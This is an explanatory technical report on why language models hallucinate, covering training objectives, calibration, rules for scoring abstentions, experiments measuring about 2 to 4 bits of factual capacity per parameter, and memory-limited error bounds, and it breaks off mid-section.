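# Model Capacity, Fit to Training Data and Hallucination in Language Models

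## What capacity, fit and hallucination mean

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by picking likely continuations, one piece at a time. Its parameters are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine those probabilities, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

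A language model can get a person's birthday wrong for several reasons. The training text may have contained the right date but the model didn't retain it, the text may have had the wrong date, or the date may never have appeared. A larger model would plausibly fix only some of these errors, so it helps to separate them before asking how model size affects hallucination.

### How a language model is trained

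The first stage, pre-training, uses a very large body of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. Take the sentence "Ada Moreno was born on 14 March", about an invented person, and treat the date as a single token. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the date that actually came next, and computes a loss:

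loss = −log₂ p(14 March | "Ada Moreno was born on")

A model with no information spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates and has a loss of about 8.5 bits. A model that puts 90% on 14 March, the correct date, has a loss of 0.15 bits. The program averages the loss over many tokens, adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch of text.

This formula has no term for whether the text is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion post to the Kalai paper, points out that pre-training text has no true-or-false labels. Training on a page with the wrong date changes the parameters as much as training on a page with the right one.

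Language models get most of their knowledge from pre-training, according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six fully open models. The team trained the largest, with 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens, and then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully selected text under the same objective. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

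Fine-tuning trains the base model to answer questions. Developers continue training with the same loss on a much smaller set of example questions and answers, such as "When is Ada Moreno's birthday?" followed by "14 March". *Controllable AI* (2026) describes this stage as drawing out and formatting existing abilities more than adding new ones.

Preference training comes next. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, which gives any answer *y* to a question *x* a score *r(x, y)*. In the common version, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out, the scores fit a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

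P(answer A preferred to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points gives A about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) explains that putting all the probability on one top-scoring answer would earn the highest reward, so developers add a penalty for moving far from the pre-trained distribution. If the people comparing answers cannot check Moreno's birthday and prefer a definite date to "I don't know", the reward model will score guesses higher. Developers can also reward models for not guessing. The K2 Team trained one version of their largest model specifically on following instructions and declining to answer.

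### Capacity, fit and calibration

Capacity is how much information a model can hold about its training data, and researchers have measured it in bits per parameter. An arbitrary birthday takes up to 8.5 bits, so a million birthdays take up to about 8.5 million bits, plus the information needed to tell the people apart.

A model underfits when it fails to capture regularities or facts in its training data. It overfits when it fits particular training examples in a way that makes it worse on other inputs. Memorisation means storing specific content that nobody could infer from the rest of the data. A model must memorise birthdays to answer questions about them correctly, because a date such as Moreno's follows from nothing else in the text. A model that stores Moreno's birthday and answers correctly has memorised without overfitting.

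A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. In the standard example, which Kalai and colleagues use, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A calibrated model may still have very little information. If it gives each date a probability of 1/365 of being an unknown person's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but if it has to produce a date it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

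Pre-training tends to produce models that are at least roughly calibrated, and Kalai and colleagues give a short argument for why. Suppose the statements that a model rates as likely make up 60% of what it writes but only 50% of its training text. Scaling down the probabilities of those statements by a common factor would lower the loss, so training will usually make this adjustment if it can. The argument covers calibration only at one threshold between likely and unlikely, not at every level of confidence. It also stops applying once developers train the model on rewards. After pre-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were correct, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

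Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". In this report, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model, so an abstention is not a hallucination. The literature does not define the term consistently. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles from five major conferences, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

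### Why the textbook curve fits poorly

Introductions to machine learning usually explain overfitting with two curves. Error on the training examples falls throughout training, while error on held-out examples falls at first and then rises as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training set. These curves come from settings where a model makes many passes over a small dataset, whereas most pre-training so far has used most of the text only once or a few times.

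When a model trains in a single pass, it predicts each batch before learning from it, so the training loss already measures performance on new text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore treated smoothed training loss as an unbiased estimate of test loss. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) checked this on other training runs and found that the two matched to roughly the sampling error of the held-out measurement. The gap between training and test loss shown in textbook overfitting curves does not appear, and remedies for overfitting become unnecessary. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, made results worse in one-pass training of models of up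 to 1.4 billion parameters.

Neither the training loss curve nor the held-out loss curve can show whether a model has stored a fact that occurs once in its training text. If Moreno's birthday occurs once, the training program records the loss on it once, before the model could have stored it. Loss on held-out text about other people does not show whether the model stored her birthday either, since their birthdays do not follow from hers. To find out, someone has to ask the finished model about a person who was in the training data, preferably in different words from the training text.

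The textbook curve returns when text is scarce. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained a model of 150 million parameters for 100 epochs (full passes) on 75 million tokens. Held-out loss reached its minimum at epoch 16 and rose for the rest of training. The case is extreme, since the usual rule calls for about forty times as much text for a model of that size, but the researchers expect pre-training to rely more on repetition as fresh human text runs short.

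Evidence that fine-tuning follows the textbook curve is mixed, even though its small datasets make that seem likely. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) held the number of updates fixed and found that more passes over fewer worked solutions gave better scores on hard mathematics and science questions. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (2025) used only one epoch of preference training and still found that stopping early mattered. Both results concern general performance and provide little evidence about recall of facts.

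### Four sources of false answers

*Underfitting* occurs when a model has too few parameters, or too little training, to learn its training data precisely. For example, a model may give a composer's birthday as 12 March even though dozens of biographies and concert programmes in its training text give it as 14 March.

Overfitting can make a model confuse two people with the same name. Suppose a footballer named Daniel Reyes was born on 2 May and a chemist of the same name was born on 19 October. The training data contains thousands of near-identical pages with the footballer's birthday, but only a handful with the chemist's. When asked for the chemist's birthday, the model answers 2 May. Judged by the answer alone, this can look like underfitting, because a model too small to separate the two men would make the same mistake. Retraining without the duplicated pages would help distinguish the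 two causes. If the model had relied too heavily on those pages, it should now answer 19 October.

A model can hallucinate because its training data is wrong. Suppose a reference site misprints an actress's birthday as 8 June instead of 8 July, and other sites copy the error. A model trained on these sites answers 8 June, which is false but has a low training loss because it matches the data. Models repeat popular misconceptions, known as imitative falsehoods, in the same way, because people write them so often.

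A model can hallucinate when its training data lacks the fact it needs. For example, a village schoolteacher's birthday appears nowhere in the data, but the model supplies a date because it has seen many sentences of the form "was born on". OpenAI gives the similar example of a classifier that has to state a pet's birthday from a photograph, a task at which any algorithm will fail.

Now suppose that only the parameter count grows, while the text, the number of passes and the later training stay as they were. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for the average loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

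L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by finite training on a sample of text. Raising N shrinks only the second term, so it reduces underfitting caused by too few parameters but not error caused by missing evidence, which falls under the third term. The third term also includes loss from ending training too soon. No term rises with N, so the formula cannot represent overfitting. It also does not account for errors in the data, since reproducing a widely copied misprint lowers the loss.

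These considerations suggest four hypotheses.

| Source | False answers if only the parameter count grows | Reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underfitting | Fewer | More room for facts that the text contains | Large models still miss well-documented birthdays |
| Overfitting | Possibly more | More room to fit particular pages closely | Large models separate namesakes better than small ones |
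| Wrong data | Possibly more | Closer reproduction of the text, errors included | Large models pick the true date where most pages have it wrong |
| Missing evidence | No change | Extra parameters add no dates to the text | Large models state fewer false dates for absent people without abstaining more |

Some evidence already supports the overfitting row. When *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited every model to four passes over a fixed dataset, larger models had lower training loss and eventually higher held-out loss. But weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, improved the results considerably, so the effect of size depends on how developers train the models.

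The boundaries between the four are not always sharp. If a birthday appears exactly once in the training data, a model's failure to recall it could count as underfitting or as missing evidence, depending on how much one expects from a single exposure. Some false answers also fit none of the four. Kalai and colleagues add errors on questions that are too hard to compute and on questions unlike anything in training. Kim and colleagues separate errors that disappear when someone rewords the question, where the model evidently had the knowledge and misapplied it, from errors that survive every rewording they tried. The second kind includes both underfitting and missing evidence, so one cannot distinguish those two by rewording alone.

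### Two measures with one name

The prediction that hallucinations from missing evidence will not change assumes that the model keeps guessing as often as before. If it learns to abstain, it still cannot give the schoolteacher's birthday, but it no longer gives a false one. Any measure of hallucination therefore needs a rule for handling abstentions, and published "hallucination rates" use different rules.

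The overall hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions, which equals the share of questions answered minus the share answered correctly. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) uses this measure. The conditional hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model states something false when it fails to give the right answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use this rate in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 factual questions, and count partly correct answers in the denominator.

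Suppose that two models each answer questions about 100 birthdays, with these invented results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Overall rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 50% |
| Larger | 70 | 24 | 6 | 24% | 80% |

The larger model gives fewer false birthdays, so its overall rate is better. Its conditional rate is worse because it abstained on only six of the 30 birthdays it didn't get right. *KGHaluBench* (2026) uses a different denominator, the number of questions attempted, for one of its rates, which would give 67% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger.

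Real models show the same split. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. It therefore answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, but this is about 57% of the questions it did not get right. For LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, this conditional rate is 8%, the third lowest on the list.

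The two measures can also agree. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The two models are about equally accurate, but the newer one has a much lower overall rate (26% against 75%) and conditional rate (33% against 99%). A model that abstained on every question would score zero on both, so neither rate means much without accuracy.

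## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

A larger model should be able to hold more facts, and researchers have tried to measure how much capacity each parameter adds. Most experiments have found a limit of about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but models reach it only after training on each fact many hundreds of times.

### Measuring stored facts in bits

A fact that could take any of n equally likely values needs log₂ n bits, which is where the 8.5 bits for a birthday come from. A model's loss on the fact shows how many of those bits it still lacks:

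bits stored = log₂ n − loss

The model that put 90% on Ada Moreno's true birthday has therefore stored about 8.4 bits. A model that has learned only that she was born in March spreads its probability evenly over 31 dates, so its loss is 5.0 bits and it has stored about 3.6 bits. A count of right answers would miss this partial knowledge.

Adding up the stored bits measures capacity only if the facts are independent. In ordinary text, a model can infer some facts from others, so its loss on a fact can fall even if it hasn't stored that fact. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models only on randomly generated data.

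### About 2 bits per parameter for facts

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies for millions of fictional people. They drew each name from 160 million possible names and picked a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun at random. These attributes have 2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person on top of the name. A program turned each record into six English sentences. It chose among 50 templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, so the training text repeated the same facts in different words. The models followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters.

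To count stored bits, Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on the tokens that carry facts and ignored the loss on filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". With losses in bits per person, N people and P parameters, the capacity ratio is

R = N × [(log₂ 160,000,000 − name loss) + (47.6 − fact loss)] / P

If the data contains N people, even a perfect model asked to name one of them has N equally good choices, so its name loss cannot fall below log₂ N. Names therefore add at most log₂(160,000,000/N) bits each, which is 4 bits when N is ten million. Allen-Zhu and Li also proved that a model with these losses on random data must have at least roughly this many bits in its parameters.

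When the models saw each fact 1,000 times, the best model on each dataset stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. Models learned the data almost perfectly if it required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference, and the newer Llama and Mistral designs gave similar results.

The models could also use what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and then asked about the other half. Accuracy dropped noticeably, by a factor of 1.2, only in models right at their capacity limit. This required biographies with varied wording. When each person had a single fixed biography, models stored nearly as many bits but could give almost none of the facts as answers after fine-tuning.

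The ratio varies a good deal with training and storage conditions. The values below are approximate, and some were converted to bits from a reported loss factor.

| Condition | Bits of useful facts per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 8-bit numbers | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, then rounded to 4-bit numbers | 0.7 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with 7/8 of the text junk | 0.05 |
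| The same, with a marker before each useful passage | 0.5 |

The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, each appearing so rarely, often less than once on average, that the models learned almost nothing about them. The harm therefore came mainly from slower learning of the useful facts, and more exposures recovered much of the loss. Filler that repeated the same 1,000 biographies did no harm. The marker, a special token comparable to a website's name at the top of a page, helped because models learned on their own which passages were worth storing.

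### About 3.6 bits per parameter for random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-2-style models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings instead of text. Each string had 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries 704, and no part of it helps to predict the rest. They trained the models on sets of different sizes. To measure memorization, they subtracted each model's total loss on the strings from the strings' total information.

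Models memorized small training sets completely. As the sets grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at a ceiling that depended on the model's size. The ceiling averaged between 3.5 and 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained with 16-bit numbers, and 3.83 with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision added only 9% to capacity. One model ended training roughly a fifth below its ceiling on one of the two largest sets, and nearly a half below it on the other. Morris and colleagues expected longer training to close the gap.

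They then repeated the experiment with web text, counting as memorised only the information that a reference model could not have predicted. Models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. After that, they held less about each passage and became better at predicting new text. Loss on held-out text rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it, a pattern called double descent. One explanation is that a model without room for every passage has to save space by recording what the passages have in common. Birthdays have almost nothing in common, so a model trained on too many of them must store some imprecisely or leave them out.

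### Why the two figures differ

The two experiments count different things. Every token in a random string counts toward the total, but the biography models also had to handle hundreds of sentence templates that don't count. A biography model must also produce a birthday when given a name, whatever the wording, while a model trained on random strings only has to continue each string from its opening tokens.

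Morris and colleagues also trained for longer. About 36,000 strings would fill a model of 7 million parameters, and their training schedule would have shown it each string some 57,000 times, while each biography was shown 1,000 times. Longer training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, showed models simple facts up to 40,000 times and still measured only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger datasets. However, they required perfect recall of every fact, which lowers the figure.

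Random strings do not always give the higher number either. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters trained while the main model stays unchanged. An adapter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignored partly learned strings. For questions about named people, the 2-bit figure measured on facts is more relevant, because a model can recall those facts from a person's name.

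### Whether capacity grows in proportion to size

Both main experiments suggest that a model with twice the parameters can hold twice as many facts, but Basareh and colleagues dispute this. They trained one-layer versions of the transformer, the standard network design for language models, on random triples of the form (Paris, capital of, France) and searched for the narrowest one that could recall them all. A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had, and found that the necessary width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A network with 4,617 parameters outside its token table could recall 49,920 facts.

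Those 4,617 parameters alone cannot hold the facts. Each fact has 16,640 possible answers, so the whole set contains about 700,000 bits. That is about 150 bits for each of these parameters, more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can store. The token table holds the rest. It has a row for every entity, so it grows with the dataset, and here it made up 99% of the model. Counting every parameter gives the 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter reported above, and this figure levels off as the datasets grow.

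In another experiment that supports this, they kept the number of facts at 9,216 but reduced the number of entities from 9,216 to 96, which shrank the table. The necessary width rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the parameters, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter with the large table and 1.8 with the small one. The facts had moved from the table into the rest of the network, which needed a similar number of parameters to store them.

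In theory, much smaller models could hold as many facts. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that roughly √N parameters are enough for N facts. But N random yes-or-no facts contain N bits, so each parameter would have to carry about √N bits, more than a fixed-precision number can hold when N is large. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a construction in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to F log F for F facts. When each fact has about F possible answers, the information in the facts also grows in proportion to F log F, which is consistent with a constant number of bits per parameter.

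### From 1.6 billion birthdays to a real model

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, or about 1.6 billion birthdays at 8.5 bits each. Allen-Zhu and Li believe 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, which they estimate total about 20 billion words. The 14-billion-bit figure is an extrapolation, since the largest models in their main experiments had about half a billion parameters.

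Real models store far fewer than 1.6 billion birthdays, partly because they must also store names. Suppose full names come from a pool of a trillion combinations. By Allen-Zhu and Li's formula, each person then takes about 10 more bits, and the total drops to around 740 million people. A model could do without most of these extra bits if it were only ever asked about people in its training data. It needs the extra bits to detect unfamiliar names, and without them it would give a birthday for anyone.

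How often the training text repeats a fact matters as much. If it states each birthday 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity halves again, to roughly 370 million birthdays. Most people's birthdays appear far fewer than 100 times. Rounding the finished model to 4-bit numbers, which makes it cheaper to run, would remove about two-thirds of its maximum capacity if done with the method Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

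The same parameters also have to hold grammar, vocabulary, arithmetic, programming and everything else in the text, and there is far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store less than 4 gigabytes.

### Measuring knowledge in released models

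Nobody can directly count the bits of knowledge in a commercial model, because the facts in its training text are neither random nor fully known. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead uses a test of 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask for the founding year of an institution or the research field of a computer scientist. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six "landmark" models of increasing capability answered them correctly. The third tier, for example, contains questions that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did not. The seventh contains questions that none of the six answered.

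Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910), and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. Capacity can grow in proportion to size even though scores grow this slowly, because there are many more facts at each higher level of obscurity.

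The fit is close partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark model answered and a larger one missed, so the test favours questions on which size helps. Li's main check was to predict each model's size from a curve fitted to the other 92, with a median error of 1.48-fold. This shows that the curve is not just fitting individual models, but it does not correct for the selection of questions.

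Li also used the curve in reverse to estimate the sizes of models whose developers keep them secret. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the calibration models have more than about a trillion parameters.

Changing the scoring rule can shift such estimates even further. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that Li's original code raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting this and removing 131 doubtful questions cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion to about 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and later removed the penalty for wrong answers and 89 flawed questions.

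When wrong answers carry no penalty, a refusal scores the same zero as a wrong answer, so a cautious model looks smaller than it is. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of questions and Sonnet 4 refused 85%. On Li's curve, the gap in scores would correspond to a roughly 22-fold difference in size. A change in willingness to answer is a much more likely explanation, although we can't tell from the scores how many of the refused questions Sonnet 4 could have answered.

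### Total and active parameters

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides parts of the network into blocks called experts and runs only a few of them for each token. The number of parameters active for any one token is therefore much smaller than the total. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's calibration set, total parameter count predicted scores better than active parameter count, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41.

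Sturb and LawrenceC point out that this comparison exaggerates the difference. Most of the active parameter counts fall between about 10 and 40 billion, and such a narrow range lowers R² even when predictions are fairly good. In the first version of Li's results, the typical error in estimating size was 1.49-fold with total parameters and 1.69-fold with active ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts, which used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. If only active parameters stored facts, capacity per total parameter should have fallen more than elevenfold, but it fell by a factor of 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) adds a weaker hint. It studied small models whose parameters developers had rounded to very low precision, and found that two mixture-of-experts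 models kept their knowledge of word meanings unusually well.

### Whether facts need more room than skills

Li argues that skills can be compressed but facts cannot. A founding year somewhere in the last five centuries takes about 9 bits to store, however well a model reasons. A procedure such as long division applies to endless cases, and a better training method might fit it into fewer parameters.

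In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) tested whether facts and skills make different demands on model size. They fixed the amount of computation and looked for the best way to split it between a larger model and more training text. Across nine budgets and models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters, the best split for factual questions used a larger model and less text than the best split for programming tasks. The training mix contained almost three times as much factual text as code, which might have explained the result, so they varied the share of each at the smallest budget. With equal shares, factual questions still did best with more parameters, and the best size grew faster as the share rose. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress, but they measured only the best model size and used programming as a stand-in for reasoning.

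Other work on reasoning is consistent with this. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that knowledge kept improving with size, while most of the gains in reasoning came between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) found that performance on reasoning over a network of linked facts peaked at a certain model size and then got worse. That size depended on the complexity of the network of facts.

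Li tested whether newer models score higher on obscure facts than older models of the same size. Other researchers had proposed the "Densing Law", a trend in which models' ability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If this applied to obscure facts, scores for models of a given size should have risen by 1.29 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over a similar period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Sturb and LawrenceC reanalysed the first version of the data in several ways, including with a separate baseline for each developer, and the trend in factual scores stayed close to zero.

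This is good evidence that knowledge per parameter has improved much more slowly than reasoning, but it does not rule out some improvement. The top of the interval is 4 points a year, the same gain as making a model about 1.8 times larger.

The argument from information theory gives the number of bits a fact needs, but it doesn't set a limit on facts per parameter either. The number of bits a parameter holds depends on training, as the twentyfold loss from junk text showed. Cleaner or better-labelled text could therefore raise the number of facts per parameter without compressing the facts.

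Some facts are compressible too. Basareh and colleagues found that smaller models could recall the same number of facts when the data contained relations that ran both ways, as with siblings, or relations that followed from two others, as with grandparents. This happened only with their more thorough tuning. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays can't be compressed in this way.

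## Facts seen in training but stored too coarsely

When training data contain more facts than a model can hold, the model must leave some out or store them imprecisely. Two papers work out which errors follow from limited memory alone, even if the data are correct and include the fact in question. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) calculates how often a learner with limited memory must be wrong about facts it has seen. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) calculates how much memory a model needs to tell facts from plausible falsehoods, and shows why a model without enough memory can be confidently wrong.

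### The lowest possible error with limited memory

Wang and colleagues consider N questions, each with K possible answers. Their argument has five premises:

- The correct answers are random and independent, so a learner cannot work out one from another.
- The learner sees the correct answers to M of the questions, which are a random sample of the N.
- It keeps at most B bits of information about those answers.
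- It knows which questions it has seen, without using any of the B bits.
- It must answer every question without looking anything up, and the test draws evenly from all N questions.

The share of wrong answers then has a lower limit, which they call the coverage-compression bound:

error ≥ (M/N) × δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term counts errors on questions the learner never saw. These make up 1 − M/N of the total, and a guess among K answers is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K. The first term counts errors on facts the learner did see. Its memory has B/M bits for each of these, and δ(B/M) is the lowest error rate that this many bits allow. With log₂ K bits or more per fact, the learner can store every answer exactly, so δ is zero. With fewer bits, δ is the error rate D that solves

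log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1) = B/M

where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

This equation comes from a counting argument. A memory of B bits has 2^B possible states, and each state produces one list of answers to the M seen questions. Suppose a fraction D of the answers in a list may be wrong. Correcting the list would then take about M × h(D) bits to identify the wrong answers, plus log₂(K − 1) bits to replace each one with the right answer. The memory and these corrections together must supply the M log₂ K bits that the true answers contain. Dividing by M and rearranging gives the equation.

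The full proof reaches the same conclusion using mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The memory can contain at most B bits of information about the answers, and no way of reading it can add more. Wang and colleagues also show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the limit when M is large, so the bound cannot be improved under these premises.

### An example with 160 bits

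Suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and the learner has 160 bits of memory. One exact answer takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the memory can hold about 48. The bound then gives these error rates:

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Error on seen facts | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 0.011 | 0.891 |
| 500 | 0.32 | 0.653 | 0.875 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 0.787 | 0.855 |
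| 5,000 | 0.032 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Training the learner on 500 facts instead of 50 makes it much less reliable on the facts it has seen, but slightly lowers its total error. With 500 facts, seen questions contribute 0.1 × 0.653 = 0.065 to the total error and unseen questions contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A learner can do better than guessing with only a third of a bit of memory per fact. Suppose each of 500 facts is a random digit, and 2^160 lists of 500 random digits are written down before training. A typical list matches the facts in about 10% of places, but the best one matches in about 35%. The learner uses its 160 bits to record which list is best, and so gets about 173 of the 500 seen facts right. If it had stored 48 facts exactly and guessed the other 452, it would have got only about 93 right. Spreading the memory across all the facts therefore gives more right answers, but the learner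 has no record of which ones are right, so it can't rely on any of them.

If a learner with limited memory can choose what to store, it can always ignore extra facts, so more training data never raises its lowest possible total error. Wang and colleagues therefore expect diminishing returns from more data. Total error would rise only for a reason besides limited memory, such as new facts interfering with old ones, or a test that asks mainly about the facts competing for space. In the example, errors on the original 50 facts would rise from about 1% to 65% if the learner spread its memory over 500.

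More memory reduces these errors. After 1,000 facts have been seen, the lowest possible error on them is 0.734 with 160 bits of memory, 0.531 with 640 and 0.096 with 2,560. This fits the hypothesis that underfitting becomes less common as models grow, as long as the number of facts sharing that memory does not grow as quickly.

### Tests on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models

Wang and colleagues tested for this pattern by teaching existing models invented facts. Each fact paired a random name with a random digit, so guessing gives 90% errors. They trained only adapters, small sets of extra parameters. An adapter's rank sets its size: at rank 64 it has 16 times as many parameters as at rank 4. The error rates for Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on facts it had been taught were:

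| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

Errors rose with the number of facts, and larger adapters could store more facts before failing. Errors rose in the same way in three other models at rank 16. With 8,192 facts, the error rate was 29% for Qwen3-32B, 43% for the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 33% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason step by step.

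The DeepSeek model also did worse when the question used new wording. With 512 facts, it got 3.5% of direct questions wrong and 15.2% of paraphrased ones. With 8,192 facts, the figures were 33% and 57%. On names absent from training, its error rate stayed close to 90% throughout, as the second term of the bound predicts.

An adapter's rank is only a proxy for B, the number of bits in memory. How much an adapter stores also depends on which parts of the model it modifies, how it is trained, and the model's design and numerical precision. An adapter of the same rank is larger on a larger model, so comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B does not hold adapter size fixed.

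These adapters also probably weren't full. The digits for 8,192 facts contain only about 27,000 bits, while a rank-4 adapter on Qwen3-8B has roughly 3 million parameters. Adapters in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* stored about 2 bits per parameter, which would be ample for both the digits and the names. But Qwen3-8B was trained on each fact only 20 times, in two wordings over ten passes, so slow learning or interference between facts could explain many of the errors. Training the same adapters for longer would help show whether they had run out of room. The experiments show that models can fail on facts they were trained on, and fail more often as the number of facts grows, but they don't confirm the bound's numbers.

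### The memory needed to recognise a fact

The coverage-compression bound assumes that the learner can tell which questions it has seen without using any memory to record them. This assumption is generous, since recording which 50 of 5,000 questions it had seen would take about 400 bits, more than twice the learner's total memory in the example. A learner given this record could also avoid false answers entirely by storing 48 facts exactly and declining every other question. Guo and Li calculate how much memory such a record requires.

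They consider a large set of plausible statements, such as every combination of a name and a birthday. A model reads a statement and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. The premises are:

- The facts are a random selection from the plausible statements, so no pattern reveals them.
- They are a very small share of those statements.
- Every statement outside the known facts counts as false, which is called a closed-world assumption.
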